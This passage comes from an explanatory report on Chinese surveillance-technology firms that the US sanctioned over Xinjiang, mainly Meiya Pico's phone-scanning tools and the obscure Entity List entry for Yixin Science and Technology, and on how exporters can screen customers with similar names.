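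In June 2017, Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Authorities Take Further Steps Towards Total Digital Surveillance* quoted a police officer who said residents must bring phones, tablets, USB drives and notebook computers to a police station, where the authorities would install software that opened "everything" on them. This was also compulsory and covered computers, but it came a year before the date the Treasury gives, and the police were to install the software.

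A month later, Urumqi residents had to install Jingwang Weishi, an Android app that searches a phone for banned files. Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content* quoted a district government directive that attributed the app to a technology company affiliated with the city's police. That description doesn't fit Meiya Pico well, since it is a listed company from Xiamen. Jingwang may also have had a version for computers. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* (2017) mentions an online product description that said it could get past a Windows password and open the hard disk.

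The Treasury may therefore have attributed Jingwang to the wrong company. It may also have misunderstood the desktop program that works with MFSocket, which police run on their own computer and not on the phone owner's, or it may have had evidence that it did not publish. Until such evidence appears, the claim should not count against Meiya Pico.

BXAQ, also called Fengcai, is another app easily confused with Meiya Pico's. Border guards in Xinjiang put it on travellers' phones. The German security firm Cure53 analysed it in 2019 for the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded programme that supports internet freedom. The Hacker News (2019) reported that names in the source code suggested a unit of FiberHome, a partly state-owned telecommunications manufacturer, had developed it. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* (2018) reported that the fund's researchers had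 also examined Jingwang and found that it sent data unencrypted to a central government server.

| App | Whose phones | Where the data goes | Likely maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFSocket and Massistant | People whose phones police stop to check or confiscate | A police computer connected to the phone | Meiya Pico |
| Jingwang Weishi | Xinjiang residents, from 2017 | A central government server | A company affiliated with the Urumqi police |
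| BXAQ (Fengcai) | Travellers crossing Xinjiang's borders | The app uploads it in a compressed file | A unit of FiberHome |

### The scale of the searches in Urumqi

The best figures on phone searches in Xinjiang concern the Jingwang app. They come from a police database leaked to the American news site The Intercept, which described it in *Revealed* (2021). In 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a previously unreported part of the database and found the results of nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app searched each phone about nine times on average.

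The app used a list of about 50,000 files that police considered violent or terrorist. The list included a hash for each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Identical copies of a file have the same hash, so software can find them quickly without interpreting their contents. The app flagged about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 850.

Of the 1,000 or so different files found on the flagged phones, 57 per cent were common religious material, including readings from the Quran, and only 4 per cent called for violence. The proportions are different when counted by phone, because some files turned up on many phones. Nearly 42 per cent of the flagged phones held violent or gruesome material, while 12 per cent held common religious material. The list did catch some disturbing content, but its violent files included footage of Mexican drug cartels, and having watched such a video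 is poor evidence that somebody is a terrorist.

A match could lead to detention. Human Rights Watch had earlier obtained a list of more than 2,000 people held in a camp in Aksu prefecture. About 10 per cent were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared flagged material.

Human Rights Watch identified the search results as Jingwang's because their format exactly matched the app's output, and it does not mention Meiya Pico in its analysis. None of the 11 million searches can therefore be attributed to the company's tools. There may be an indirect connection, since Byler's account of the swords gives 53,000 flagged files, close to the 50,000 on the police list. A longer version of that list also appeared in BXAQ, so police evidently shared it between systems. Meiya Pico's scanners may well have used it too, but confirming this would require a copy of the scanners' list.

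### The company's silence

Meiya Pico did not respond when Chen and Meng asked for comment in 2019. By then it claimed about 40 per cent of mainland China's digital forensics market, and its annual profit had reached $44 million, five times the figure for 2011.

Meiya Pico, like iFlytek, can argue that its products are for ordinary policing, since Cellebrite, an Israeli firm, sells comparable equipment. In most legal systems, though, police need specific grounds for suspecting someone before they copy that person's phone. Baimurat's job was to stop people because they were Muslim and then use the machine to look for grounds for suspicion. A manufacturer that worked closely with the Xinjiang police would have found it hard not to know this.

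### After the listings

The Treasury's measure bars Americans from buying or selling Meiya Pico's publicly traded securities, or investments designed to track them, but does not freeze the company's assets. The Treasury put Meiya Pico on a list named after China's "military-industrial complex", but in its announcement it cited the company's work in surveillance technology and did not accuse it of supplying the armed forces.

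The loss of American shareholders probably matters less to Meiya Pico now that the state owns it. The company began as an independent firm in 1999, and a state-owned enterprise gradually absorbed it, according to *A Long Shadow* (2025), a report by Turquoise Roof, a research network that studies Tibet. In December 2023 it became SDIC Intelligence Xiamen Information, after the State Development and Investment Corporation, a large state holding company. The US restrictions still apply, but the 2019 Entity List entry gives only the old name, so an exporter checking a customer under the new name could miss it.

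The company kept working for police in regions with large minorities. In mid-2023 it won a contract worth about $1.32 million to build two laboratories at the Tibet Police College in Lhasa, according to The Record's *Chinese firm tied to Uyghur rights abuses now training Tibet police*, which cites Turquoise Roof's analysis of the procurement documents. One laboratory is for practising cyber attack and defence, and the other for collecting and analysing electronic evidence. The order included intrusion simulation software, forensic workstations and evidence storage.

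Greg Walton, who co-founded Turquoise Roof, says the laboratory gives local police the means to target Tibetan dissidents at home and abroad. The documents show that the college bought the training equipment, but Walton is predicting how it will be used. His prediction is reasonable, because police have arrested at least 60 Tibetans since 2021 over alleged phone or internet offences. But in 2023 Human Rights Watch thought police in Tibetan areas were mostly checking phones by hand, without special tools. Turquoise Roof expects police to use Meiya Pico's equipment on the phones they seize, partly because Cellebrite has reportedly left the Chinese market.

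Byler found the handheld scanners also being tested elsewhere in China, among the Hui in Ningxia and the Yi in Yunnan, and in customs inspections in Shandong. The company's best-documented activity abroad is teaching digital forensics to officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme, on instructions from China's Ministry of Public Security. Lookout counted 29 participating countries by September 2019, and the company now puts the number at 30. Meiya Pico has also worked on projects to build forensics laboratories in Southeast and Central Asia, according to a summary of research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Turkistan Times' *Mapping more of China's tech giants*. The number of countries does not show whether police use the training against fraud or against dissidents.

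In 2018, Russian military investigators bought two Meiya Pico products and a Cellebrite system for five million roubles (about $74,000). The sale is often cited, but Lookout thinks it was probably annulled because the resellers had used falsified licences. Russian authorities arrested the owner of one reseller for fraud in October 2018.

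## Yixin: a listing without published evidence

Almost everything public about Yixin Science and Technology comes from its few-line entry on the Entity List, which does not make clear which Chinese company the US government meant. More is public about the other two companies. Police purchase notices name an iFlytek subsidiary, and researchers have analyzed Meiya Pico's software.

### What the entry contains

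In the October 2019 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed four aliases for Yixin: Yixin Technology, Yuxin Technology, Yuxin Science and Technology, and Ecguard. It also listed four addresses, which refer to only two places. One is 216 Qiantangjiang Road in Urumqi, which appears once with "Road" and once with "Rd." The other is the 17th floor of a building in the Chaoyang district of Beijing. Its street appears once partly translated, as "Beijing Agricultural Exhibition South", and once spelled out from the Chinese, as "Nongzhannanli". Officials seem to have combined records from different sources without noticing that they matched.

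The entry includes no product, contract, customer or act. The only charge against Yixin is "enabling" abuses in Xinjiang, and the same charge is made against the seven other companies. According to the rule, however, the committee in charge of the list made the required determination for each of the 28 organisations, so the government presumably has a file on Yixin.

Yixin's Urumqi address is on the same road as the regional public security bureau and Meiya Pico's office, but the road has more than 300 street numbers. The entries for the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua list Urumqi offices on other streets, so surveillance suppliers evidently do not need to be near police headquarters. The address is a reason to look for a connection between Yixin and the police, but it does not prove one.

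### Which company is it?

Chinese companies register their names in Chinese characters and often use an English name only for convenience. "Yixin" spells two syllables, each of which can stand for many different characters. Yixin Group, a car-finance company traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange, has the same English name, but nothing connects it to the sanctioned firm. The entry gives neither the Chinese characters nor a registration number, so nobody can look the company up with confidence.

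Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), a law firm's client briefing, gives the Chinese name as 颐信科技有限公司, or Yixin Technology Company Limited. The firm has offices in Beijing and Shanghai and may well have had good grounds for this name, but the briefing does not explain where it came from. The name may also be incomplete, because it does not begin with a place of registration, as Chinese company names usually do and as Megvii's and Meiya Pico's do in the briefing. The name also does not account for the "Yuxin" aliases, since its first character is pronounced "yi".

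溢鑫科创 is another possible rendering. Its first two characters are also pronounced "Yixin", and its last two are short for scientific and technological innovation, fairly close to "Science and Technology". But web searches find no page that uses this name, so no evidence supports treating it as the listed company or as a separate firm.

General web searches for the English name, Ecguard, 颐信科技 and the Beijing address also found no company website, register entry or Chinese press report about the firm. The searches did not cover China's company registers or tender databases, or the Yuxin aliases on their own. This is a large gap because the best evidence against iFlytek came from a police procurement notice, and a similar notice could exist for Yixin.

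Descriptions of Yixin's business conflict. Radio Free Asia called it a nanotechnology company, and Data Center Dynamics' *US sanctions Chinese tech companies including SenseTime over human rights abuses* called it a "nanotech firm". Neither gave a source. One may have copied the other, or both may have relied on the same mistaken report. The news story in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA Govt widens trade blacklist to include eight Chinese artificial intelligence companies* gives a line of business for iFlytek, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yitu but only a name for Yixin.

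Another law firm went further than the rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019) described all eight companies as "deeply rooted in the surveillance and artificial intelligence sectors" and said the government had alleged that their "technologies and products" were used in the repression. The rule says only that the companies were enabling the repression, and does not mention their products. The description fits the other seven reasonably well, and the author may have assumed that it also fitted Yixin.

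No source establishes that Yixin deals in surveillance, data or nanotechnology. The name Ecguard sounds like a security product, which would suit a police supplier better than nanotechnology does, but this is a guess based only on the name.

Commercial databases add little because they copy the government's entry. The OpenSanctions record *Yixin Science and Technology Co. Ltd*, meant for companies that screen their customers, repeats the aliases and all four versions of the addresses. It lists legal form and status as "not available".

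In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in eight companies over surveillance of Uyghurs, but Yixin was not one of them. The Taipei Times (2021), citing a Financial Times report, named Meiya Pico and Yitu among the eight. Yixin's absence is weak evidence about its conduct, since the Treasury also left out iFlytek, whose dealings with the Xinjiang police are much better documented.

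### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee, a group of agencies, controls the list. Under the regulations, it may add a party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can also add anyone acting on such a party's behalf.

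"Articulable" means that officials must be able to state the facts, though they need not do so publicly. American courts use the same phrase for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street, which is far less than a conviction requires. The test rules out a listing based on a hunch, but the facts about Yixin could be anything from a signed contract with a police bureau to an intelligence report about a planned sale.

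The regulations give only examples of activities contrary to US interests, not a full list, and in 2019 the committee treated complicity in repression as one such activity. The Commerce Department later made this explicit when it listed five of Hikvision's subsidiaries. Wang reported in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that the department had confirmed "protecting human rights worldwide" as a criterion.

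Because a majority can add a name but removal has to be unanimous, a single agency can keep a company on the list. When the Treasury does not take part, the committee has four members, and three votes are enough to list a company. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, at least three of the four would support it 82 per cent of the time, but all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time. In practice, agencies consult each other and tend to agree more often than this, so the gap is probably smaller, but the rules still favour keeping a company listed.

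Changing an entry also takes a unanimous vote, so one agency could block the committee from adding Yixin's Chinese name or dropping an alias that belonged to somebody else.

Companies get no warning before they are listed, because the 2018 law behind the export controls exempts listings from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before putting it into effect.

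### Getting off the list

Under the export regulations, a listed company can ask the committee's chair in writing to remove or change its entry, and must give reasons. The member agencies then vote, and a refusal is final within the Commerce Department. A company can argue that it never did what the government alleges, or that it has stopped. Yixin would find either argument hard to make because the published charge does not specify what it did, although the company may know.

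Removal can be quick when both sides know what the problem is. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that a Chinese unit of the electronics distributor Arrow came off the list in November 2025. It received approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action.

Several of the companies listed with Yixin objected at once. Lai and Lv (2019), in *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban*, reported that iFlytek planned to appeal to the relevant US departments. SenseTime asked the US government to re-examine its case, and Megvii said the decision lacked "any factual basis". iFlytek also said that only 0.01 per cent of its income the year before had come from the United States, so it may have cared more about its reputation and supplies than about American customers.

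Lai and Lv's report includes no statement from Yixin, and there is no public sign that the company has appealed. Companies can appeal without announcing it, so Yixin may have tried and failed. It may also have closed, changed its name or not needed American goods. Any of these could explain its silence, whether or not it was guilty.

### For and against secrecy

The US government has good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Information about the Xinjiang police may come from an employee, a former officer or a relative of a detainee, any of whom could be arrested if Beijing identified them. The risk is greater with a small firm, because few people know about each of its contracts. Officials may also fear that Chinese authorities will take down procurement notices once Washington cites them.

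Yixin's obscurity is some evidence that the committee had specific information. Officials could have chosen Hikvision from newspaper reports, but probably not Yixin. Something must have brought it to their attention, though that could have been a poor tip or confusion with another company.

Advance notice would also give a company time to stockpile American parts. This argument is weaker for the larger companies in the October 2019 listing, which had expected trouble. An analyst told Lai and Lv that Hikvision and Dahua had been buying more core components since the start of the year, and Dahua's inventory had reached 3.4 billion yuan (about $470 million) by the middle of 2019. A small company like Yixin may have been less prepared.

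Even if the Bureau needs to keep its evidence secret, it could still give a brief reason for listing Yixin. It sometimes does this for individual companies. In another rule, it said that Chengdu RML Technology had supplied the Chinese armed forces with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. A similar sentence about Yixin, such as "supplied phone scanners to police in Urumqi" (an invented example), would give outsiders a specific claim to check without exposing an informant.

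Leaving out the company's Chinese name is even harder to justify. Company registrations are public in China, so publishing a name or registration number would reveal nothing about how the government learned of Yixin's conduct. Publishing either would let journalists look for contracts, exporters recognise the company and unrelated firms show that they are not on the list. The government may not have known the registered name, but that would raise the question of how well it knew the company.

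### Screening a customer called Yixin

A supplier in any country may receive an order for US-controlled parts from a company with a name like "Beijing Yixin Technology". The supplier's screening software will probably flag the name, and an employee must decide whether the buyer is the listed company. If 30 Chinese firms used such a name and each were equally likely to have placed the order, a match on the name alone would be right only one time in 30.

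The employee should ask for the customer's business licence, which shows its Chinese name, registered address and 18-character registration number. These details cannot settle the matter as they normally would, because there is no official Chinese name or number to compare them with. If the characters are 颐信科技, the name Hogan Lovells gives, the match becomes more worrying. But Hogan Lovells may have the wrong name, so that match would not be conclusive, and different characters would not clear the customer.

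The addresses are more useful. The supplier should treat a company at 216 Qiantangjiang Road or on the 17th floor of the Beijing building as the listed one unless it can show otherwise. A different address is weaker evidence that a company isn't the listed one, since the government published these in 2019 and companies move. The employee can ask about earlier addresses, any office in Urumqi, past use of the name Ecguard and who will end up using the parts. If doubt remains, the supplier can ask the Bureau or apply for a licence. Many suppliers will turn the order down instead, so an innocent company may lose business because of its name.

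Name-matching software can also produce false connections. FEOC Platform's *Yixin Science and Technology Co. Ltd*, a page on a commercial site that checks suppliers for American clean-energy tax credits, still showed Yixin on the Entity List in 2026. It also placed Yixin on three other federal lists, including the Treasury's list of parties Americans generally may not deal with. The entries it matched belong to other companies, Mornsun Guangzhou Science and Technology, AECC Aero Science & Technology and ShenZhen Consys Science & Technology, whose names share every word of Yixin's full name except "Yixin". The site warns that it matches by name and tells users to verify the result, but anyone who reads only the summary will think Yixin is under much heavier sanctions than it is.

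A name check can also miss the listed company if it orders through an affiliate. Hogan Lovells warned exporters to make sure that a legally separate affiliate was not acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed firm. The check will become harder if the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, because suppliers will then have to find out whether Yixin owns at least half of a customer. A shareholder register that names a "Yixin" will not show whether it is the listed one.
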